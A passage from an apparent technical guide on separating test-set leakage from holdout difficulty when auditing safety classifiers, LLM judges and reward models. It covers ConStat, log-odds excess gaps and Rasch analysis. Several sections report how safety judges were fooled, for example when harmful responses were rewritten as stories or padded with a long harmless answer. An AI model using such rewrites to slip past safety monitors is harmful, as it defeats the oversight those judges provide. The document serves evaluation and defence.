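| Reference 2 | 85% | 80% | 5 | 15% → 20% |
| Reference 3 | 90% | 87% | 3 | 10% → 13% |

The references lose 4 points on average, so we would expect the suspect to score 90% on the holdout. It scores 81%, which makes the excess gap 9 points.

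This calculation assumes that a harder holdout lowers every evaluator's score by the same number of points. That assumption may not hold, because the last column shows that each reference makes about a third more mistakes on the holdout than on the development set. If the suspect did the same, its error rate would rise from 6% to about 8%, not to 10%.

On the log-odds scale, equal steps are worth fewer percentage points near 100% than near 50%. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes 1.99 and 94% becomes 2.75.

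1. Convert the references' scores. Reference 1 falls from 1.99 to 1.66, Reference 2 from 1.73 to 1.39, and Reference 3 from 2.20 to 1.90.
2. Average the three falls, which gives 0.33.
3. Subtract this from the suspect's 2.75, which leaves 2.43.
4. Convert back with 1 / (1 + e^−2.43). The expected holdout score is about 92%.

The suspect falls short of that by about 11 points. The two methods differ by 2 points because the suspect starts closer to 100% than the references do, and a given increase in difficulty should lower a score by fewer points when it starts near 100%.

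The estimate of the inflation also depends on the direction of the prediction. Adding 0.33 on the log-odds scale to the suspect's holdout score of 81% gives an expected development score of 85.5%, 8.5 points below the actual 94%. If a tester suspects that the development set has leaked, this second figure is the better estimate, because it starts from the score that the leak shouldn't have affected.

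### Which scale to use

Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers. Researchers there plot many models' accuracy on a familiar test set against their accuracy on a shifted one, and call a model's distance from the fitted line its effective robustness. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that converting both accuracies to log-odds gave the best straight-line fit. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, use the same form:

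expected score on the second set = expit(w × logit(score on the first set) + b)

Here logit converts an accuracy to log-odds, and expit converts log-odds back to an accuracy. The method above fixes w at 1 and estimates only b. Fitting w to the three references as well gives w = 1.11 and raises the expected holdout score to 92.5%. The change is small, but all the references score between 85% and 90% on the development set, so both versions must extrapolate to 94%.

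*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that the line predicted the performance of weak image models less well on three of the paper's shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A. This is another reason not to use LlamaGuard-3-8B as a reference for a classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts.

Economists face the same choice of scale with difference-in-differences, where they subtract the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) points out that the two groups may move in parallel in logarithms but not in raw levels, or the reverse. An excess gap that appears on only one scale is therefore weak evidence, but the gap in the example is clearly positive on both.

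### A bootstrap over shared items

The excess gap also needs a confidence interval, which the tester can compute with the same bootstrap that works for F1 and kappa. All the evaluators judged the same items, so their errors are related. Each time the tester resamples the items, they should therefore keep every evaluator's verdict on each item and then recalculate the excess gap.

If the holdout happens to contain several unusually hard items, all the evaluators tend to get them wrong, and subtracting the references' gap cancels most of the effect. With 400 development items and 150 holdout items, the standard error of the 9-point excess would be 3.9 points if the evaluators' errors were independent. If each pair's results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 14.5 points. Resampling each evaluator separately would lose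 this correlation and make the interval too wide.

This bootstrap treats the three reference evaluators as fixed, but another three might have had different gaps. The observed gaps of 3, 4 and 5 points have a standard deviation of 1 point. With so few references, a 95% prediction interval for another such evaluator's gap runs from about −1 to 9 points. The suspect's gap of 13 points lies outside this interval, but a gap of 8 points would have been inside it.

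An excess gap can be more informative than the raw gap, even with few items. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, DeepSeek's exact-match gap of 6.7 points could have been due to chance. But the other four judges matched the human labels more often on the holdout, by 4.3 points on average, so DeepSeek's excess gap was 11 points. Two of those four were the same GPT model with different settings, so the four judges were closer to three independent references.

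### Choosing reference evaluators

A good reference evaluator was not exposed to the suspected leak, is about as accurate as the suspect evaluator, and was trained on similar kinds of data, but these requirements often conflict.

Models older than a benchmark can serve as clean references for it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with language models. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine of the benchmarks had no clean model, because nearly every model was newer than nearly every benchmark. A larger collection of 69 models had a few clean ones, but they were old and weak. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure changed sign depending on how they weighted the items. They got a stable estimate only with a benchmark released midway through the models' training dates,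 so the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

Differences in training data can create an excess gap without any leak. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on two datasets, ImageNet and YFCC, using a third set as the shifted test. Whichever dataset the familiar test set came from, the models trained on that dataset appeared to lose more on the shifted test. Similarly, if the development set consists of jailbreaks and the holdout doesn't, a safety classifier trained on jailbreaks could lose more than one trained on toxic comments, even if neither had seen any test items.

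Shi and colleagues address this by using one familiar test set for each training distribution and predicting the shifted score from both. In another experiment, models trained on ImageNet scored 3.9 points above the prediction on CIFAR-10.2, a small-image test set, when the prediction used one familiar set, but only 0.6 points above it when the prediction used two. Applying this method to evaluators would require a second development set that resembles the references' training data, and few testers have one.

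Comparing the suspect evaluator with a version of it retrained without the suspected items avoids most of these problems. Liu and colleagues trained cleaned Skywork models that serve this purpose, and the comparison showed no sign of inflation.

In Young's study, the best available references for Qwen3Guard are WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, because they also caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts. If all three classifiers got nine of the ten new benign prompts right, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell by 61 points and the others' by 47 and 39, so the new prompts were much harder for all three. Qwen3Guard's excess drop is about 18 points on the raw scale, or 27 on the log-odds scale. But nobody has established that WildGuard and Granite Guardian weren't trained on the public prompts either, and if they were, leakage may explain part of their drops.

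### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test for language models. The original benchmark plays the part of the development set. A second benchmark plays the part of the holdout, and can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new items that a language model wrote in the same style, or a different benchmark for the same task. The test works as follows:

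1. Score a group of reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues chose 20 from well-known developers.
2. Add a model that guesses at random.
3. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on up.
4. Fit a smooth curve through these pairs. It gives the expected score on the original benchmark for any score on the second one.
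5. Look up the suspect's expected score and subtract it from the actual one. In the paper's illustration, a model with 60% on the second benchmark should get 37% on the original. It gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.
6. Redraw both the items and the reference models many times, repeat the calculation, and derive a confidence bound and a p-value.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested these choices on simulated clean models, which a good test should rarely flag. Comparing the two scores directly gave false alarms whenever one benchmark was harder than the other. Adjusting for the mean and spread of the references' scores failed when the relation between the benchmarks was nonlinear. An excess gap based on an average has the same weakness.

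Scores are paired by rank because noise in individual scores flattens a curve fitted to each model's own two scores. This can pair one model's score with another model's. In the simulation with noisy references, skipping the sorting made the p-values unreliable, as did redrawing only the items and treating the reference models as fixed.

The random guesser can't have learned anything from a leak, and it anchors the low end of the curve. Adding it helped in a simulation with only five references of similar ability, where the curve otherwise fit their noise. Five references is a realistic number for testing safety classifiers, where a coin toss could serve as the random guesser.

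### How well ConStat works

To validate the test, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on benchmark items under many settings, which produced 70 models. They dropped nine whose training had gone wrong. Each model was trained on only half of a benchmark, so the difference between its scores on the two halves gave the true inflation. With reworded items as the second benchmark, ConStat detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. With newly written items, it detected 98.4% of all 61, and its estimates tracked the true inflation closely (r² = 0.94). The best of the older methods detected 84.8% of the 46 and 70.5% of the 61, even with thresholds tuned on items known to be clean.

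These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, in percentage points:

| Training | True inflation | Estimate from reworded items | Estimate from new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items, five passes | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Test items, one pass | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Test items mixed with other data, one pass | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Reworded test items, five passes | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |

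Reworded items detected only part of the inflation, because a model that has learned an item also does better on a paraphrase of it. They detected no inflation in a model trained on reworded items. The new items gave much better estimates, though these were a few points too high in all four cases. On GSM8K, both versions of the test missed only one model, a Phi-2 with a true inflation of about 6 points.

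All of these models answered questions. Dekoninck and colleagues say the test applies to any model with a measurable score, which would include LLM judges and classifiers, but they didn't validate it on either.

ConStat also defines contamination more broadly than the leaking of test items. It counts any inflated score that doesn't carry over to similar tests, however it arose. The three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard scored 7 to 8 points too high on GSM8K compared with new items of the same kind. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that this could be because people had selected these models from thousands of candidates, which would make the inflation a case of selection optimism.

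The choice of second benchmark can create a false sign of contamination. Microsoft's Phi-2 appeared to have a GSM8K score inflated by 36 points when the comparison was MathQA, another mathematics test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the difference in format was responsible, since GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and MathQA requires it to choose an option immediately. Comparing a judge's scores on two tasks could produce the same false alarm if only one of them allows reasoning.

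### Contaminated references and later criticism

ConStat measures inflation relative to reference models, so its estimate excludes any inflation from leaks they share with the suspect model. Dekoninck and colleagues partly address this by testing each reference model against the others. Using new items as the comparison, they found four cases of significant inflation, from 3 to 8 points, across three reference models. They removed one, Mistral 7B, which also looked suspicious on other benchmarks. They kept the other two to avoid more false positives, because contaminated reference models make the test less likely to flag a clean model.

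Testing references against each other finds a reference that differs from the rest, but not a leak that has reached all of them equally.

Later work has mostly criticised this dependence on references. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says that ConStat needs a defensible reference and that its evidence is statistical rather than causal. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) object that ordinary users often don't have references known to be clean. They also planted leaks in four models and estimated that 76% of the effect carried over to paraphrases (interval 50% to 113%). This result, like ConStat's own, supports using new items rather than reworded ones.

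Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the answers that Dekoninck and colleagues had released for 47 public models on four benchmarks. For each model, they subtracted accuracy on reworded items from accuracy on the originals, and corrected for the difference a clean model would show. The correction was essential on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, because clean models lost about 21 points there from the rewording alone.

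They then looked for models that stood out from the median of the 47 on both reworded and newly written items. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs did: Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B on the knowledge test MMLU. ConStat had not flagged either Qwen model on those benchmarks. It had flagged Yi-34B, but on two other benchmarks. Two reasonable methods applied to the same answers disagreed about which models looked contaminated, probably in part because they define the expected score differently and set different thresholds.

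Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination among these models is largely uniform and rarely changes their ranking. They have good evidence that the ranking rarely changes, since rankings on original and reworded items have a correlation of 0.997. But they acknowledge that their method can't detect a leak that helps all the models equally, so it can't distinguish uniform contamination from none.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two ways contamination audits fail. Some are invalid because the clean comparison set differs in content from the suspected one, and others are too small to detect the leak. It cites tests by Zarzecki and colleagues on 25 models, in which only 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct and differences in content caused false positives. Adding more items would help only with the second problem.

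### What different patterns suggest

The pattern of gaps across evaluators can narrow down the explanation, though each pattern has an innocent reading and a worrying one.

| Pattern | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| All evaluators fall by similar amounts | The holdout is harder or uses another label definition | All the evaluators may have had the same leak |
| One evaluator falls much more than the rest | A leak, or tuning, specific to that evaluator | It may have different training data or a different policy, or the difference may be chance |
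| Relatives of the model that labelled the development set fall, and others don't | Label contamination | Unrelated evaluators may share the labeller's mistakes, and relatives may share real strengths |
| All evaluators rise | The holdout is easier or has cleaner labels | The holdout may have leaked to all of them |

Reward models all score lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, by about 20 points. Part of the drop comes from the harder format, which has three rejected responses instead of one. The original 27B Skywork model, for example, scored 93.8% on the older benchmark. If it were equally accurate on each of the three comparisons and they were independent, it would get all three right 83% of the time. The format could therefore account for up to about 11 of the 18 points it lost. The rest may come from harder prompts or from leakage of the old prompts, which could have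 been in training data that many reward models share, such as Preference 700K.

When only one evaluator's score falls, the cause may be chance, since one of many evaluators will often stand out that way. *MathConstruct* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, compared models on original and reworded problems, using an approach like ConStat's. OpenAI's o1-mini did 4.0 points better on the originals, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. That would be significant on its own, but it wasn't after a correction for testing 12 models. Young compared nine classifiers, and Qwen3Guard's fall is far too large to be explained by chance in this way. It could still reflect a difference in training data or in what each classifier counts as harmful.

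**Scores fall for judges related to the labeller.** This pattern is easy to miss, because an unrelated judge that shares more than half of the labeller's mistakes would also have a positive gap in the two-judge example above. The pattern can also appear without contaminated labels. If GPT-4 labelled the development set and the holdout contains more of a task on which GPT models are weak, their scores will fall further than those of other judges even if every label is correct. Comparing the judges within each type of task would help separate this effect from contamination.

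When every evaluator scores higher on the holdout, as the four alternative judges did in the study by Kochelka and colleagues, the holdout texts may have been easier, or the humans may have labelled them more consistently. If the holdout was a public benchmark, though, the tester should first check whether the evaluators had trained on it.

### When the references share the leak

The most serious mistake is to subtract a leak as if it were difficulty. Let D be the number of points that the harder holdout costs every evaluator, and ℓ the number that an evaluator gains on the development set from leakage. On the raw scale,

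gap = D + ℓ

excess gap = ℓ_suspect − average ℓ of the references

Comparing the suspect's drop with the references' drop cancels out the holdout's difficulty, but it also cancels out whatever the references gained from leaks of their own. In the example with the 94% suspect, the references lost 4 points on average, and the scores alone can't show why. If the holdout is harder and the references are clean, the leak raised the suspect's score by 9 points. If the holdout is no harder and the 4 points come from leakage, the leak raised it by 13.

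If every evaluator had trained on the same leaked file and gained 13 points from it, the excess gap would be zero and the holdout would wrongly appear to be 13 points harder. Adding more evaluators with the same training data would make this conclusion look more certain. An evaluator that had not trained on the file would have no gap, and therefore an excess gap of −13 points. A tester who removed outliers before averaging would then remove the only clean reference.

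Testers should therefore check what the references trained on before looking at their gaps. For reward models and safety classifiers, a tester can train a small reference on data that contains none of the development items. This reference will probably be less accurate than the suspect, which makes the choice of scale more important, but the tester can be fairly sure that the reference's gap doesn't come from a leak in that training data.

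## Telling a harder or differently defined holdout from leakage

A gap that is too large to be explained by chance, selection optimism or class mix may still come from the holdout itself, because its labels may follow a different definition or its items may be harder. Testers should check the definition first, since this often only requires reading the evaluator's documentation and the labelling instructions for both sets.

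### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents a small detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks and compares it with other detectors on two test sets. One is the paper's own awall-test, which has 50 prompts written by a language model. The other is 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark. ProtectAI v2, Protect AI's prompt-injection detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on awall-test and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors.

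Neves and colleagues attribute this result to memorisation. The model that wrote awall-test may have reproduced well-known public attacks, and ProtectAI v2 could have been trained on those attacks. They infer this overlap from how awall-test was made. Because the set is proprietary, Protect AI is unlikely to have trained on the file itself. A perfect score on 50 items is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

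The two sets also differ in what counts as a positive. Neves and colleagues describe the positive class in JBB-Behaviors as harmful content. A request for help with a burglary is harmful, but it doesn't try to override a model's instructions, so it isn't a prompt injection. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a classifier with two outputs, benign and injection, and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks".

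Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran the same detector on a large collection of public datasets:

| Kind of prompt | Share that ProtectAI v2 flagged |
|---|---|
| Attempts to extract a secret password | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% |
| Indirect injections (hidden in emails, tool outputs and the like) | 8.0% |
| Plainly harmful requests | 0% |
| Benign prompts | 4.2% |

ProtectAI v2 (*deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*) flagged none of the 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, although it flagged 4.2% of benign prompts. A detector that had never been trained on harmful requests should have flagged a few by accident. The datasets listed for the detector include a copy of XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. Protect AI may have labelled both kinds "benign" because neither is an injection, which would have trained the detector to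 let harmful requests through. That would explain the zero, but it is a guess.

### Memorisation or definition?

ProtectAI v2 caught none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. AdvBench dates from 2023, and one of the detector's listed datasets has 2024 in its name, so AdvBench is older than the detector. If the detector recognised only attacks that were public when its builders trained it, it should have caught these requests and missed newer ones. The difference in definition therefore explains the result on JBB-Behaviors much better than memorisation does.

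A difference in definition doesn't explain the 8% on indirect injections, since these are prompt injections by any ordinary definition. Fomin had to convert conversations into plain text for this detector, which may have hurt its performance, but it may also plausibly rely on familiar attack phrases. Newly written English injections would be a fairer test for memorisation in ProtectAI v2 than JBB-Behaviors.

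The score of 0.000 is also odd because Neves and colleagues say they report each detector's best F1 over a range of thresholds. Half the prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmful, so a detector that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 0.67. A full search over thresholds therefore could not have ended at zero. ProtectAI v2's AUC was 0.600, a little better than chance.

GuardNet itself fell from 0.92 on awall-test to 0.71 on JBB-Behaviors. Neves and colleagues attribute the drop to threshold calibration and distribution shift, but they don't consider either explanation for ProtectAI v2. GuardNet also had an advantage because one of its three networks had trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful content.

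A tester can often measure a definition mismatch without rerunning the detector, by relabelling the holdout under the detector's own definition and recomputing recall. Suppose a holdout contains 40 plainly harmful requests, 10 injections and 50 harmless prompts, and the detector flags nine of the injections and nothing else. Its recall is 9/50, or 18%, if "positive" means harmful (including injections), and 9/10, or 90%, if it means only injections.

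### Judges that keep their own policy

A tester can write the holdout's definition into an LLM judge's prompt, but the judge may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including three safety-specific ones, under several safety policies. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under a stricter one, every mention of a sensitive topic counted as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources.

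On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15. Leaving out the original policy changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02. Apparently the judges had been using a boundary learned in training that happened to match the original policy.

The judges didn't simply fail to understand instructions. When Alloula and colleagues declared that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges labelled everything correctly. This policy counted harmful prompts as safe, and the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya still got 15–45% of them wrong. When the prompt asked for "class 1" or "class 2" and didn't mention safety, the judges adapted to the two realistic policies more than twice as well.

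We can estimate the gap that such a mismatch would open. Let q be the share of holdout items on which the two definitions disagree, and p the judge's accuracy under its own definition. If the judge ignores the new definition and its mistakes are spread evenly, its score falls by

q × (2p − 1)

With p at 90% and q at 15%, the judge loses 12 points without any leakage.

This kind of gap can also look specific to one evaluator. Some judges adapted better than others, and those that changed more verdicts under one new policy tended to change more under the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65). Less adaptable judges would therefore show a larger gap on a holdout with a new policy, and subtracting the gap of more adaptable reference evaluators would leave an excess that looks like leakage.

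One check is to rerun the holdout with neutral class names. If the judge's score rises, the definition was probably part of the problem. This isn't possible with safety classifiers that have fixed output labels, so relabelling is the only option.

### Changes of style and vocabulary

Even with the same definition, a change in how responses are written can cause a large gap. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful by a majority of three human labels. A language model rewrote each response three times, as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels agreed with the originals on at least 99% of the rewritten responses in each style. The table shows the share of harmful responses that four safety judges missed.

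| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful responses when they read like stories. Each percentage comes from only 50 responses, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise is 12 responses. WildGuard's 10-point rise is only five, which could be due to chance.

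The narrative style itself is a better explanation for the judges' lower accuracy on the narrative versions than memorisation of the original responses. Eiras and colleagues say that several of the judges may have trained on this dataset or on similar data. But if the judges had relied on memorised text, their accuracy should have fallen whenever the wording changed. The bulleted versions changed the wording too, and all four judges were slightly more accurate on those than on the originals.

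Eiras and colleagues also appended a long harmless answer to each response. WildGuard then missed every harmful response, and its F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.00. ShieldGemma's accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.82 on the same modified set. A collapse to zero is therefore not by itself evidence of memorisation, even when another evaluator improves.

Unfamiliar vocabulary can also make a holdout harder, especially if builders collect it later than the development set. Alloula and colleagues assembled 194 English prompts that contain slang or refer to events from after July 2024, near the end of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the new term to the prompt raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.09 for GPT-OSS to a slight loss for Qwen3. If such explanations close part of the gap between development and holdout scores, that part probably comes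 from unfamiliar words.

### Judges on the outputs of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a much larger audit of judges on responses to adversarial attacks. The researchers sampled 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open language models using five methods, ranging from simply asking to automated jailbreaks. Human labellers rated the responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. They report 6,442 labelled responses in one place and 6,642 elsewhere. The second figure matches the total of the 2,370 responses they labelled themselves and the 4,272 that hired labellers rated.

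They then balanced the responses so that each combination of model and attack had as many harmful as harmless ones, which left 2,746 responses. The four judges did little better than chance on these. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because JailJudge's AUC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

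Leakage is unlikely to explain these poor scores. The HarmBench classifier was judging answers to requests from HarmBench itself, so if anything, the familiar prompts gave it an advantage.

However, the way the researchers chose the responses made the test unusually hard. They labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Every harmless response in the set was therefore one of StrongREJECT's false positives, and the ordinary refusals were mostly gone. By the paper's counts, the labellers rated 5,205 responses harmless and 1,437 harmful. (The percentages printed beside these counts are swapped.)

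This filter could have a very large effect. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. A judge that is right on 57% of the flagged responses and 99% of the rest is right on almost 95% overall. If its development set had the same mix of responses and its holdout had only flagged ones, its accuracy would be 38 points lower on the holdout. Teams that build holdouts from disputed or escalated cases can expect a similar effect.

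The audit also shows that judges tend to fail on the same items. When all the other judges were wrong about an item, the remaining judge's accuracy was between 17% and 30% in the reported cases, compared with more than 50% overall. Keeping only the 41 requests with the most accurate verdicts raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% (a caption gives the starting figure as 53%). Some of that gain must come from the selection itself, because the same verdicts were used to choose the requests and to measure accuracy.

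### Rebuilding a holdout after the fact

To show that a holdout is no harder than the public set, testers can try to make the two match. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) describe a retro-holdout, a set written after a benchmark's release to stand in for the holdout that its builders never kept. They made one for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They wrote each new question by hand, without language models, basing it on a randomly drawn original.

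The new set had to pass four tests. Each test assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, and the new set fails if the test rejects that assumption at the 5% level.

1. **Difficulty.** Language models whose training ended before the benchmark's release answer both sets. Since the benchmark can't have influenced them, they should score about the same on each.
2. **Embeddings.** A program measures how similar the embeddings within each set are to one another, and compares this with random divisions of the pooled items.
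3. **A trained discriminator.** The tester fine-tunes BERT, a small language model, on four-fifths of the items to tell old from new, tries it on the rest, and rotates until every item has had its turn. Accuracy near 50% is a pass.
4. **Human discrimination.** People see ten labelled examples from each set. They then get groups of three items, two old and one new, and pick the new one. Guessing is right a third of the time.

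Haimes and colleagues expected many failures along the way, so they also built tools for finding the differences. An early version turned out to be less repetitive than the original, for instance, which led them to compare word frequencies. The final version passed all four tests:

| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, GPT-NeoX 20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 |
| Difficulty, Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 |
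| Difficulty, Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| Embeddings | p = 6.7% (old set) and 93.5% (new set) | Above 5% |
| Discriminator accuracy | 53.7 ± 3.3% | 50% |
| Human accuracy, 230 trials | 31.3 ± 7.1% | 33.3% |

They then ran 20 newer models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

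These results cover only the non-adversarial questions in TruthfulQA's "Misconceptions" category. TruthfulQA created its adversarial questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can filter new questions in the same way.

### Why passing the tests doesn't prove equality

The difficulty test bears most directly on the gap, but its intervals are wide. The interval for davinci-002 runs from about −11 to +5 points, and an 11-point difference in difficulty would be as large as GPT-4's apparent inflation and larger than Mistral's. The 16-point result is harder to explain by difficulty alone, but the intervals for the old models don't rule out difficulty as part of the cause.

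As with any small holdout, a non-significant result here is only weak evidence of no difference, and a smaller set would pass more easily. Builders who keep rewriting items until no test finds a significant difference will also tend to stop once the remaining differences are too small to detect, even if they are still large enough to matter.

An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. The tester decides in advance how large a difference is tolerable, such as 3 points, and accepts the new set only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The new set would have failed on all three old models with a 3-point margin, and passed only on GPT-NeoX with a 5-point margin. For a model that gets half the items right, a 90% interval of ±3 points takes about 1,500 items in each set, and the new set would still pass at the 3-point margin only if the observed difference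 were almost exactly zero.

The other three tests don't measure difficulty. A discriminator might distinguish the sets by punctuation that doesn't affect difficulty, or fail to detect that the new questions need an extra step of reasoning. Haimes and colleagues also tried their tests on 50 published questions from GSM1k, another team's imitation of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. BERT distinguished the two sets slightly better than chance, although the GSM1k team had used human reviewers to check their similarity. This result doesn't show that the GSM1k questions were harder.

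### Pre-release evaluators

A safety classifier or LLM judge can replace the old language models in the difficulty test if the benchmark could not have influenced it. Its underlying model, fine-tuning data, prompt and threshold must all predate the benchmark. A judge built on a three-year-old model may still have a prompt that someone tuned on the benchmark last month.

A judge can be older than a benchmark but newer than some of its sources. The original Llama Guard came out in 2023, before JailbreakBench, but the JailbreakBench data that Eiras and colleagues used includes examples from AdvBench, which is older than Llama Guard. Llama Guard is therefore a pre-release evaluator only for the newer items. An old judge that helped label or filter the benchmark doesn't qualify for any item, for the same reason that GPT-3 would be a poor reference for TruthfulQA's adversarial questions.

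If no suitable evaluator is still available, a small reference model trained on clean data can replace it. The model counts as pre-release if all its training data predates the benchmark, even if the model itself was built later.

A weak evaluator, whether old or newly trained, can miss a difference in difficulty between two test sets. Haimes and colleagues compare an old model to a primary-school pupil who takes two mathematics tests, one covering every school year and the other covering the lower years and university. The pupil might get the same score on both, because everything above a certain level is equally impossible. A classifier that recognises only crude insults could likewise score the same on two sets whose jailbreaks differ greatly in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues tried to improve their old models' performance with worked examples, a prompt that encouraged truthful answers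 and permission to give several answers. For an old LLM judge, the obvious equivalent would be worked examples in the prompt.

### Item difficulty and the Rasch model

A single gap averages over all the items, but difficulty varies from item to item. The Rasch model is the simplest version of the curve that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels, with no floor or ceiling and the same steepness for every item. It needs only an ability θ for each evaluator and a difficulty b for each item:

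P(right verdict) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is 2 units higher, it is 88%.

The model can fit a uniform set of items quite well. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* applies it to 36,450 responses from 81 language models on 450 prompts, with one-fifth of the responses held out for testing. The fitted abilities and difficulties predicted which held-out responses were right with an AUC of 0.899, compared with 0.924 on the responses used for fitting.

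If a holdout is only harder, its items have higher difficulty values (b), and those values are the same for every evaluator. A leak makes some items easier for one evaluator than its ability would predict. Educational testers call this differential item functioning, where two test-takers of equal ability have different chances of getting the same item right.

### A small example

Suppose a tester divides the items into four blocks of equal size and compares two suspect evaluators with a group of reference evaluators.

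| Block | References | Difficulty b | Expected for θ = 0.5 | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, written in-house | 90% | −2.20 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Development, public | 80% | −1.39 | 87% | 97% | 87% |
| Holdout, direct requests | 70% | −0.85 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Holdout, role-play | 60% | −0.41 | 71% | 71% | 30% |

1. Set the references' ability to zero. The difficulty of a block is then minus the log-odds of their accuracy, so 80% gives −1.39.
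2. Estimate each suspect's ability from blocks that seem trustworthy, here the in-house items and the direct requests. Both suspects score 94% and 79% there, which puts θ at about 0.5.
3. Predict the other two blocks. For the public items, θ − b is 0.5 + 1.39 = 1.89, or 87%.
4. Compare the prediction with the result on the log-odds scale. Suspect 1 scores 97% on the public items, which is 3.48, or about 1.6 above the prediction. With 200 items in the block, the standard error is roughly 0.4.

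Suspect 1 does better than expected only on the public development items, which is consistent with those items having leaked. Its overall gap is 20.5 points, whereas a clean evaluator of the same ability would have a gap of only about 15. We would have missed this if we had compared gaps in raw points, because the references' gap is 20.

Suspect 2 has a much larger gap, 36 points, but scores exactly as expected on the development set. The gap comes from the role-play block, where it scores 30%. If that block has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, random guessing would score 50%. Harder items would normally push a score towards 50% rather than far below it, so Suspect 2 is probably applying a different definition to role-play. The main exception is a block of items chosen because evaluators get them wrong, like the hardest cases in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

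The result depends on which blocks the tester trusts. If the tester estimated Suspect 1's ability from the public items instead, θ would be 2.1, and the other three blocks would all look about 1.6 too low. The verdicts determine only the differences between blocks, so the tester needs other evidence, such as the date the in-house items were written, to establish which blocks are clean.

The Rasch model also assumes that one number can describe an evaluator's ability, which is often wrong for safety classifiers. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 15.2% of extraction attempts, while Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 36.7% of harmful requests and 100% of extraction attempts. A single Rasch scale would show strong differential item functioning for both classifiers even without a leak, so the tester should fit each kind of attack separately.

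### Human agreement as an outside measure

Agreement between human annotators is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any evaluator's training data. If independent annotators agree on 95% of the development items but only 85% of the holdout items, the holdout is more ambiguous, and evaluators will probably lose some accuracy on it even without leakage.

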